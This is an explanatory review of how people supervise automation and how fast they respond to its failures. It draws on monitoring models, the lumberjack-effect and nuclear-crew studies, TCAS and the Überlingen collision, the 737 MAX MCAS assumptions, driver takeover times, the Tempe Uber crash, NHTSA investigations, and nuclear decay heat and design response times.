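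The theorem has a weakness as a guide to failures, because operators learn a process's speed from its normal behaviour. A broken valve may make the temperature rise much faster than it ever has.

Another way to set the rate is to balance the cost of looking against the cost of a late discovery. Suppose each check costs c, the automation fails at a rate of λ an hour, and an undetected failure loses an amount R an hour. With checks every τ hours, the average detection delay is τ/2, so the total cost per hour is

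c/τ + λRτ/2

This is lowest when τ = √(2c/λR). The faulty blending controller loses $2,000 an hour. If a check costs $25 of an operator's time and the controller fails once in 1,000 hours, the best interval between checks is five hours. If the loss were 100 times faster, the best interval would be 30 minutes. If the loss stayed at $2,000 an hour but the controller failed only once in 4,000 hours, the best interval would be ten hours.

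The last result complicates the idea of complacency. An operator who checks a more reliable controller half as often will notice failures later on average, even though they are checking at the right rate. An experimenter who compared only detection delays would wrongly conclude that reliability had made the operator careless.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* gives a different answer. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds that the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is. By that standard, participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it inefficiently, which supports the original charge of complacency.

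The square-root formula applies only to losses that grow steadily. For a sudden loss, such as the tank overflowing, the longest safe delay determines the interval, however rarely the controller fails.

### The lumberjack effect

Automation can also affect how people respond after they look, because they may lack the feel for the process that Bainbridge described. Psychologists call this feel situation awareness, which means understanding what the process is doing and what it is likely to do next.

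The lumberjack effect is the claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but makes human performance worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall." Software that recommends an action has a higher degree of automation than software that only diagnoses a problem, and software that also carries out the action has a higher degree still.

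Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested the claim in 2014 by combining 18 studies. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that each study had to vary the degree of automation and measure performance on the automated task. It also had to measure either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness beforehand. Across the studies, a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also poorer situation awareness and a poorer response to failures.

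Experiments with AutoCAMS, a process-control simulation of a spacecraft cabin's life-support system, look more closely at what happens after a failure. Participants have to find and manage faults in the air supply. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) gave participants an aid that helped them through several routine faults, then failed just as a new fault appeared. Participants became significantly worse at diagnosing and managing faults. Instructions meant to make some of them more engaged and accountable made comparatively little difference.

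In 2015, Wickens, Clegg, Vieane and Sebok used the same kind of task to compare two ways an aid could fail after a run of perfect performance, by disappearing or by giving wrong advice. Both failures made diagnosis slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wrong advice is harder to notice than a missing aid because it looks like right advice. This suggests that silent failures are more dangerous even when people have time to think.

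The main weakness of the 18-study analysis is its reliance on students. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the studies used anyone else. In those four, a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance in one study, worse performance in another and no significant difference in the other two. Wherever the studies measured workload, awareness or performance after a failure, the correlation with degree of automation was zero.

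Those zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the scoring method gives a zero whenever a difference is not statistically significant. One of the four studies had only six participants and another had three in each condition, so both could easily have missed a real effect. But the studies that support the lumberjack effect mostly used simple tasks, so neither set of results is a good guide to a control room run by experts.

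### The dispute over nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with professionals. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant and its control room in detail. A computerised system helped them follow operating procedures. Each crew worked in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

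The scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system. For about 30 minutes, the crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the relief valves had closed properly. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the system was not in the state that the next step required. The right response was to close a separate block valve.

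A disturbance such as a steam leak or pump failure then brought the relief valves into use. The crew had to close the block valve quickly, before the temperature fell too fast and the plant lost too much coolant. Finally, the reactor tripped automatically, and the same relief valve stuck open again. The experimenters made four versions of the scenario, with different valves and disturbances, and randomly assigned them to the four conditions.

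More automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or on how well they handled the stuck valve. Their situation awareness improved as the degree of automation increased, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks.

#### What failed

Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment tested a failure of the plant, a stuck valve, rather than a failure of the automation. The computerised procedure system kept working as designed, and a working aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their performance. A proper test would have made the procedure system unavailable or had it recommend a wrong step.

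The argument resumed in 2024, when a journal published fifteen commentaries on Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy of automation failure. One commentator defended the lumberjack effect and shared most of the earlier objections, but not the one about the stuck valve. The commentator considered the valve a realistic test because automation problems often result from a fault in the underlying system.

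The valve counts as an automation failure under the wide definition, but it also stopped the automation, which alerted the crew to a problem. The experiment is therefore better evidence about diagnosis and response than about how long a silent failure would have gone unnoticed.

#### Whether the crews were aware

To measure situation awareness, the experimenters asked the operators after the scenario how important various process parameters had been, and compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues replied that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The questionnaire might also have measured general knowledge of the plant. The commentator who defended the lumberjack effect added that the operators had time to work out what was going on before they answered, so their answers could reflect hindsight.

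The experimenters answered that researchers have no fully validated measure of awareness for process control, and that pausing a realistic scenario to ask questions disrupts the work. The valve problem also kept recurring, so operators had to use what they knew about it throughout the scenario. The questionnaire grew out of an earlier eye-tracking measure. In two studies, results from that earlier measure correlated at about 0.5 with results from a standard awareness test. The correlation is better evidence for the eye-tracking measure than for the questionnaire that replaced it. The reported rise in awareness is probably the study's least secure finding.

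#### Whether eight crews were enough

The experimenters acknowledged that, with only eight crews, their test might have missed a real difference in how crews handled the failure, so they repeated the analysis with data from two more scenarios in the same series. They calculated that this gave them a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect. The degree of automation still made no significant difference to response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70).

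Another objection was that a crew that had already dealt with one stuck valve would expect the next. This could have removed any difference between conditions, because the lumberjack effect concerns unexpected failures. The experimenters replied that the solution was still far from obvious. Some crews discovered the block valve, some tried less effective approaches and some never solved the problem. Even crews that had used the block valve varied in how soon they used it again. This answers the suggestion that the task became too easy, but it does not show that crews were still surprised by a fault in the fourth scenario.

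#### What the operators thought

The operators reported that higher degrees of automation made it harder to cooperate with the system and left them more out of touch with the process. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. The experimenters pointed out that the operators might simply have disliked an unfamiliar system.

A second commentator took a position between the two camps, arguing that because experts manage their own workload, their unease could be an early sign that an unexpected event would overload them, even if their measured performance had not yet suffered. The commentator agreed that the questionnaire probably did not capture awareness of changing conditions, but welcomed the wider definition of automation failure. The commentator also warned against drawing broad conclusions from a few expert studies and suggested using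 Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data favour "no effect" over an effect. The experimenters were interested but worried that the result could depend on subjective starting assumptions.

Defenders of the lumberjack effect also cite accidents. The commentator who defended the effect judged that 58 per cent of the cases in a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents involved poor situation awareness or people out of touch with what the automation was doing. These cases confirm that this happens to professionals, but they cannot show that the problem becomes more common as automation increases, because the list includes no flights that ended safely.

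The larger analysis suggests that procedure automation is unlikely to have had a strong general effect on these crews. It does not show what would have happened if the procedure system had recommended the wrong step without warning, which is closer to the AutoCAMS experiment in which wrong advice did the most damage. Wickens and colleagues added that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the full trade-off between better normal operation and worse failures.

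### Silent failures in a reactor simulator

Few experiments have used systemic failures like the one on the 737 MAX. A review of 164 studies of driving automation found only two that did. In most of the studies, the automation changed mode unexpectedly or handed control back to the driver.

The Halden research programme in Norway has begun to fill this gap. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes a compact simulator of a small modular reactor, in which experimenters test operators one at a time. In an example scenario, the automation keeps working towards its set goals without detecting that equipment has failed, masks the failures from the operator and counteracts other automatic systems. The researchers want to find out first whether such automation failures harm performance and safety, and then plan to test ways of helping operators deal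 with them.

The research programme has presented at least two experiments. IFE (2023), a meeting programme from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, lists a talk on operators' responses to systemic failure. IFE (2024), the programme for a meeting in May 2025, lists a talk on a second experiment. Neither document gives results. The findings, once available, will describe people working alone, whereas in a real control room a colleague might notice a problem first.

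### The missing test of process speed

None of the experiments described here varied the speed of the process while keeping the task and the failure the same. The autopilot studies come closest, because they compared fast and slow movements in the same simulated aircraft. But those failures also differed in other ways, such as whether the aircraft rolled or pitched and whether the instruments were reliable. The nuclear study varied the degree of automation in a single kind of plant.

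The claim that people are more likely to catch a failure in time in a slow domain is therefore inferred from the longer time available and from separate findings about attention and weak signals. A direct test could simulate the same plant with two levels of thermal inertia. Operators would face the same fault on the same displays, and the experimenters would record how long they took to notice it and whether they noticed in time to put it right.

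## Aircraft and cars, where seconds decide

Flight recorders and vehicle logs let investigators reconstruct failures to the second and see which stage of the response used up the time. In some accidents, nobody noticed the failure soon enough. In others, people noticed it but followed the wrong instruction, or made the right correction too late to prevent the accident.

### From traffic advisory to resolution advisory

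Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a safeguard against missed conflicts like the one in the invented air traffic case. TCAS works independently of controllers and their equipment. It queries the transponders on nearby aircraft by radio, typically once a second when they are close, and uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's position and how fast it is approaching.

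TCAS bases its alerts mainly on time instead of distance. A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet, available from the aviation safety website SKYbrary, gives the basic formula:

seconds to closest approach = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

The first alert is a traffic advisory, a voice calling "traffic, traffic" and a highlighted symbol on a display. It prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, but they should not manoeuvre on this alert alone. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", which pilots must follow immediately. When both aircraft have TCAS, their systems coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

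The warning times depend on height. These are some of the settings in the FAA booklet:

| Height of the aircraft | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet | 20 seconds before closest approach | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 20,000 to 42,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

Suppose the two invented airliners, 75 seconds from colliding, are cruising at 35,000 feet. The traffic advisory sounds after about 27 seconds. The resolution advisory, which gives the pilots their first instruction, sounds after about 40 seconds, when the aircraft are roughly nine miles apart and more than half the available time has gone.

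The TCAS software assumes that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds, with a gentle pull of a quarter of the force of gravity, and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. At that rate, one aircraft climbs about 710 feet before the closest approach. TCAS aims for at least 600 feet of separation at this height, so one crew can resolve the conflict even if the other does nothing. Each second of delay reduces the climb by 25 feet, and after about nine and a half seconds one crew acting alone can no longer reach 600 feet at the assumed rate.

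If the other aircraft manoeuvres unexpectedly, TCAS can strengthen or reverse its instruction. The new instruction relies on the pilot responding within 2.5 seconds, pulling harder and reaching a vertical speed of 2,500 feet a minute.

An alert based only on time can come too late when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 30 knots are a minute from meeting, so neither alert would sound, but a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also alerts pilots when a converging aircraft comes within a set distance, whatever the closing speed.

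Pilots have to understand an instruction as well as respond to it quickly. An older advisory, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", always meant to climb or descend more slowly. In several encounters pilots did the opposite and brought the aircraft closer together. Version 7.1 of the software replaced the phrase with "level off, level off".

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, also uses the satellite-navigation positions that aircraft broadcast, and it estimates the threat with probabilistic models. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites FAA studies in which the airliner version improved safety by 20 per cent and reduced alerts by 65 per cent. The technical standards for this version date from 2018, but the report found that no such system was in operation as of January 2026. European regulators did not recognise the standard until 2025,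 and airlines are not required to switch. The FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs in March 2022, but manufacturers can keep making the existing ones.

### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had working TCAS and were flying at 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs what happened in the two cockpits.

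| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory | TCAS issues a traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend as TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot disconnects the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
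| 13 | | Crew reports the TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |

The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. The controller was working alone because the company had for years let a second controller rest during quiet night shifts. Maintenance had also removed the visual conflict warning from the screen that night.

The Tupolev crew had noticed the danger much earlier. About two and a half minutes before the collision, they began discussing an aircraft on their display and tried to work out its position and height. When TCAS issued a "climb" instruction, the copilot pointed this out, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then said the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left, which gave the crew another conflict to resolve.

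In this accident, the controller lost time mainly by detecting the problem late. The Tupolev crew lost it mainly in the decision, since they had 36 seconds after the resolution advisory and would have needed only a few to start climbing. According to a passage from the investigation quoted in MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article by a company that sells jet flights, the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

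The Tupolev crew did not have a clear rule to follow. The BFU found the international and national regulations on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. MiGFlug notes that the pilots' guide called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization gave a resolution advisory precedence over a controller's instruction. Pilots had no more warning time than before, but they no longer had to decide which instruction to follow.

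### The four seconds Boeing allowed for

To decide how much protection a system needs, designers also have to assume how quickly pilots will respond. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down, rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that this rating depended on pilots readily recognising the problem and correcting it at once. According to ThePrint, Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash put the assumed times at one second to recognise the failure and three more to react.

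Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could set MCAS off. The pilots therefore had only the stabiliser's movement to identify, whereas the crews on the real flights also had to make sense of the false reading's other effects, such as a vibrating control column that warns of a stall and messages that the speed and altitude readings disagree.

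The NTSB compared the assumption with three flights on which a false reading triggered MCAS, and none of the crews responded as Boeing had expected. On a Lion Air flight the day before the first crash, the pilots took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, according to ThePrint, or 55 times the assumed four seconds. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft says that a third pilot, travelling in a spare cockpit seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew what to do.

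This crew survived such a long delay because they kept using switches on the control column to bring the nose back up. MCAS could move the stabiliser for about ten seconds at a time. If the pilots countered it while the false reading continued, it started again after five seconds. Each correction gave the crew more time but didn't fix the cause. They stopped the cycle by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser motor.

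The next day's crew never identified the cause. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered all but the last few activations, which they only partly corrected. All 189 people on board died. The earlier captain had reported some of the warnings to maintenance but had not mentioned the solution, which was to cut power to the stabiliser. There was time to pass this on between the flights, and because it wasn't, the next crew had to work it out in the air.

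In the Ethiopian Airlines crash five months later, which killed 157 people, the crew did use the cutout switches after the second activation. This was the right action against MCAS, but it was no longer enough by itself to recover the aircraft. The stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so the crew had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed that electrical power to the stabiliser was back on, and MCAS then activated again. The Indonesian findings, reproduced by AirInsight, describe a similar problem on the Lion Air flights: repeated activations could move the stabiliser so far out of position that the pilots could not compensate with the control column alone. The time available therefore depended on how fully the crew had corrected each earlier activation.

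Boeing had evidence against its assumption years before the crashes. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House investigation as reported by CBS News.

Three flights are too few to estimate how long pilots usually take, and other problems, such as poor maintenance, contributed to the accidents. But Boeing had used the assumption to justify a lower level of protection, so it needed to hold even for slow crews and in confusing conditions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), the Indonesian investigators concluded that a more serious rating would have led to a more rigorous analysis, which could have revealed the design's problems.

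### How long drivers take to take over

Researchers have measured human response times much more often in cars than in aircraft. In a typical experiment, a driver rides in a simulated automated car until it issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message. The takeover time runs from the request until the driver steers, brakes or switches the automation off.

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and after practice, and more slowly when holding a device or doing a task that required looking away from the road. Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers.

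Some drivers take much longer than the average of 2.7 seconds to take over. In a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 people drove a simulated car on a motorway at 70 miles an hour and were asked to take over when there was no emergency. Half of the takeovers took longer than 4.6 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do, and longer than 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest took 25.7 seconds. Some of these drivers were probably taking their time, so takeovers may be faster in an emergency. But the results show that a deadline based on the average driver would be too short for many people, even in calm conditions.

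These figures mostly leave out the detection delay, since a car can alert the driver only if its automation has detected a problem. If the automation misses a stopped truck, it gives no alert, and the driver has to notice the danger by watching the road. The delay can then last until the crash. In the De Waard experiment described earlier, half the drivers never retook control.

Drivers can also take over before the automation fails. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance. Expecting it to fail was one of their most common reasons for switching it off. They also intervened after harsh braking, jerky steering and unwanted lane changes. A driver who expects trouble at a complicated junction and takes over on the approach has no detection delay.

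These users may be unusually watchful, since Nordhoff recruited them through online Tesla communities, and 91 per cent were men. They could also describe only the failures they noticed. The interviews therefore show that drivers catch some failures early, but not what proportion.

### Ten seconds and then a stop

UN Regulation 157 includes provisions for drivers who respond slowly or not at all. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways while the driver does something else. The first version, adopted in 2020, limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130.

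When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not take over, the car waits at least ten seconds after the demand before starting a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe fault, it may start this manoeuvre immediately.

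At 130 kilometres an hour, the car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The automation must therefore keep working for at least 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre. This is feasible when the car is approaching the end of a motorway, but not when an obstacle appears 100 metres ahead. For sudden hazards, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself.

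With this design, a slow driver usually causes an unnecessary stop instead of a crash. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have found the car already stopped. Stopping in a motorway lane is not completely safe, because other drivers have to avoid the car, but it is better than continuing with no one in control. As in the takeover experiments, though, the ten seconds begin only once the car has detected that the driver needs to take over.

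The UN has also been developing rules for fully automated driving, in which nobody on board has to be ready to take over. A working party approved a draft regulation in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's main forum on vehicle rules. The draft requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use and to provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Without a driver to fall back on, the automation has to detect its own failures and bring the car to a safe state.

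### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Lidar, which appears in the table, measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
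|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her, and the software classifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as unknown again, partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
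| 1.2 | It finds her fully in the car's path and recognises a dangerous situation |
| 0.2 | The car begins to slow down and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator began to brake 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough to prevent the crash. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

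The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 44 miles an hour, or about 20 metres a second, must start braking that hard at least 1.4 seconds before it would otherwise hit something if it is to stop in time. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, slightly too late to stop. Full braking at that point would still have cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to roughly 17, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

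Instead, the car waited for one second. Uber's engineers had programmed this delay because they were concerned about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres. It gave the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard if a collision was still avoidable. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. By the time the delay ended, the collision with the pedestrian was no longer avoidable.

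The operator was supposed to cover for these weaknesses but looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up only about one second before it. By then, even an immediate, perfect response would have been too late to avoid the pedestrian. An operator watching the road would probably have had enough time. Uber also disabled the car's original automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In simulations by Volvo, which built the car, the original braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

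### Crashes investigated by the US road regulator

The Tempe crash involved one prototype, but the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found a similar pattern in cars sold to the public. In 2024, it published an analysis of 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA excluded about half of the crashes, for example because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little information. In 211 of the rest, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the collision.

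In 59 of the crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. At 30 metres a second, as in the earlier braking example, five seconds of visibility leaves a driver 3.1 seconds to begin braking for a stationary obstacle, and ten seconds leaves 8.1. Most of these drivers did not brake or steer until just before impact, if at all. The analysis covers only crashes, so it cannot show how often drivers noticed similar hazards in time.

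NHTSA's more recent investigations examine what the automation does as well as how drivers supervise it. In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the company's more advanced driver assistance, Full Self-Driving, had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. The investigation aims partly to find out how much warning and response time drivers had. Even an attentive driver may have very little time to respond when a car suddenly turns into oncoming traffic, because there may have been no visible hazard beforehand.

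In March 2026, the agency escalated another investigation into Full Self-Driving, this one about crashes in conditions such as sun glare and fog. It said that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Takeover experiments leave out failures of this kind.

Robotaxis have no driver to supervise them. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo after one of its robotaxis drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The agency opened another in January 2026 after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle and had minor injuries.

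### Faster alerts and more attentive people

Warning people sooner or making sure they pay attention would prevent some crashes. The number prevented would depend on how much time is left after the warning and how quickly the person responds.

In the earlier braking example, the driver had 2.1 seconds to start braking for an obstacle four seconds ahead. Suppose the car does detect the problem and immediately sounds an alert. The table shows the time margin for different drivers, assuming the brakes come on at the end of the takeover time.

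| Takeover time | Alert 4 seconds before impact | Alert 10 seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds (average in Zhang and colleagues) | −0.6 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| 4.6 seconds (median with no other task) | −2.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| 6.1 seconds (median while reading) | −4.0 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest driver) | −23.6 seconds | −17.6 seconds |

With a four-second warning, even the average driver brakes too late and hits the obstacle at about 17 metres a second. A ten-second warning gives most drivers enough time, although the slowest would still need the car to stop by itself. But if the automation takes four of those seconds to detect its own failure, the first three margins fall to 1.4, −0.5 and −2.0 seconds. A faster alert helps only to the extent that the automation can detect the problem early.

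The best evidence for the objection is that more attentive drivers could have prevented many of the crashes in which the hazard was visible for five seconds or longer. Attention helps less when the hazard appears late. If a car is travelling at 30 metres a second and an obstacle comes into view two seconds ahead, the driver must start braking within a tenth of a second to stop in time. The monitoring experiments also found that people have difficulty staying attentive while reliable automation does the work. This can happen even when supervision is the person's job, as it was for Uber's operator.

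Aviation has highly trained people and mature alerts, but it faces the same limits. On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan airport collided with an army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing 67 people. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB, reports that the airliner's pilots received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. They received no resolution advisory, because the collision avoidance system (TCAS) does not issue them below 900 feet during a descent. Its designers set this limit to reduce unnecessary alerts near the ground.

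In an NTSB simulation of the accident, ACAS X gave the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier, which would have given the pilots more time to look for the helicopter but no instruction to avoid it. Allowing ACAS X to issue resolution advisories down to 300 feet reduced the simulated risk of a near collision by over 90 per cent. The main improvement came from telling the pilots what to do, which shortens diagnosis and decision as well as detection. The NTSB has recommended changing the altitude limits, but a 2026 bill would only require the FAA to evaluate whether lowering them is feasible.

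Even an immediate response takes time to work. Waymo reported that its car in Santa Monica braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The comparison comes from the company under investigation, but the limit on braking follows from simple physics. To stop in time, a car travelling at 17 miles an hour and slowing at 8 metres per second squared must start braking about half a second before it would otherwise hit the child.

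## Nuclear plants and the time designed into them

When instruments in a nuclear reactor detect a dangerous condition, control rods enter the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. But the fuel keeps producing heat for days, and without cooling it will overheat and melt. Designers therefore have automatic equipment shut the reactor down and start the cooling. In their safety analyses, they assume no help from operators until a set time has passed.

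### Heat after shutdown

The chain reaction leaves radioactive fragments in the fuel, and these go on decaying after it stops. Nobody can switch off the heat they produce, which engineers call decay heat. If a reactor has run at power P₀ for T seconds, a common approximation for the decay heat P, t seconds after shutdown, is

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

The table applies this to a large reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year. The last column shows how much boiling water the decay heat would turn to steam at atmospheric pressure.

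| Time since shutdown | Decay heat | Water boiled away |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 38 megawatts | 60 tonnes an hour |
| 1 hour | 32 megawatts | 51 tonnes an hour |
| 1 day | 14 megawatts | 23 tonnes an hour |
| 3 days | 10 megawatts | 16 tonnes an hour |

More detailed methods of calculating decay heat give somewhat higher values for the first hours after a trip. A reactor that has just tripped is still producing this heat, so it is not yet in a safe state and stays out of danger only while something carries the heat away.

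The time available grows as the heat declines. Suppose 100 tonnes of boiling water stand above the fuel. If cooling stops an hour after shutdown, the water falls to the top of the fuel in a little over two hours. If cooling stops three days after shutdown, this takes more than six hours.

### The first half hour

Regulators in several countries expect a plant to handle a fault without operator action for about 30 minutes. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors, applies this to any fault that would need a response within that time. Safety systems should start automatically and be large enough to work without help. For example, a tank should hold enough cooling water that nobody has to refill it early on. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests the same 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60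 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

ONR calls the half hour a design principle, and it was not derived from measurements of how long operators need. It rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault appears, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand what is happening. If analysts estimate that a crew needs 40 minutes to work out a response, they have to use 40 minutes. The rule covers the accidents that a plant's designers must plan for. Probabilistic studies, such as those that use the NRC time model described earlier, use realistic estimates instead.

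During the half hour, operators may start a safety system early or repair one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from turning off a system that is responding correctly while the plant still needs it.

Simple tasks can justify a shorter time. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already at the controls, faces only a few possible faults and can make the load safe by stopping the crane. A reactor operator cannot reach a safe state with a single action.

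### The American standard

The US nuclear industry tried to set times for different kinds of fault in its standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, which lists conditions that designers must meet before a safety analysis can rely on an operator. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) describes an early draft. It reserved 5 minutes after the first alarm for fairly common faults, 10 for infrequent ones and 20 for the most severe, then added at least 45 seconds for each switch or valve the operator had to work.

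Suppose a fault will exceed a design limit in 15 minutes. The alarm sounds after one minute, the operator has to work three switches, and the safety system needs four minutes to take effect. If the fault is fairly common, the total response time is 12 minutes and 15 seconds, so the designer can leave the job to the operator. If the fault is infrequent, the total is 17 minutes and 15 seconds, so the designer has to automate it.

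Beare and colleagues tested the draft by timing 24 crews from three power companies as they dealt with ten faults in a reactor simulator. The table gives the estimated time by which 95 per cent of crews would have taken their first correct action.

| Simulated fault | Crews' time | Time reserved in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine trip | 54 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Leaking condenser tube | 5 minutes 22 seconds | 5 minutes |
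| Loss of condenser vacuum | 6 minutes 27 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Steam relief valve failure | 5 minutes 50 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Damaged fuel | 22 seconds | 20 minutes |

The severity of a fault did not predict how long crews took. They responded fastest to the most severe fault in the set, because its alarms were clear and the required action was simple. They took much longer to respond to the relief valve failure, partly because someone had to walk to a back panel and read a temperature recorder to find out which valve had failed.

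For most faults, the researchers timed crews from the alarm. They timed the loss of condenser vacuum from the start of the fault because crews noticed it before the alarm, probably from the generator's falling output. That time includes the delay before crews noticed the fault, and it is the longest of the ten.

A simulator also puts less stress on a crew than a real accident does, and the crews knew they were in an exercise. Even so, limited data suggested that they left out a required action more than 5 per cent of the time.

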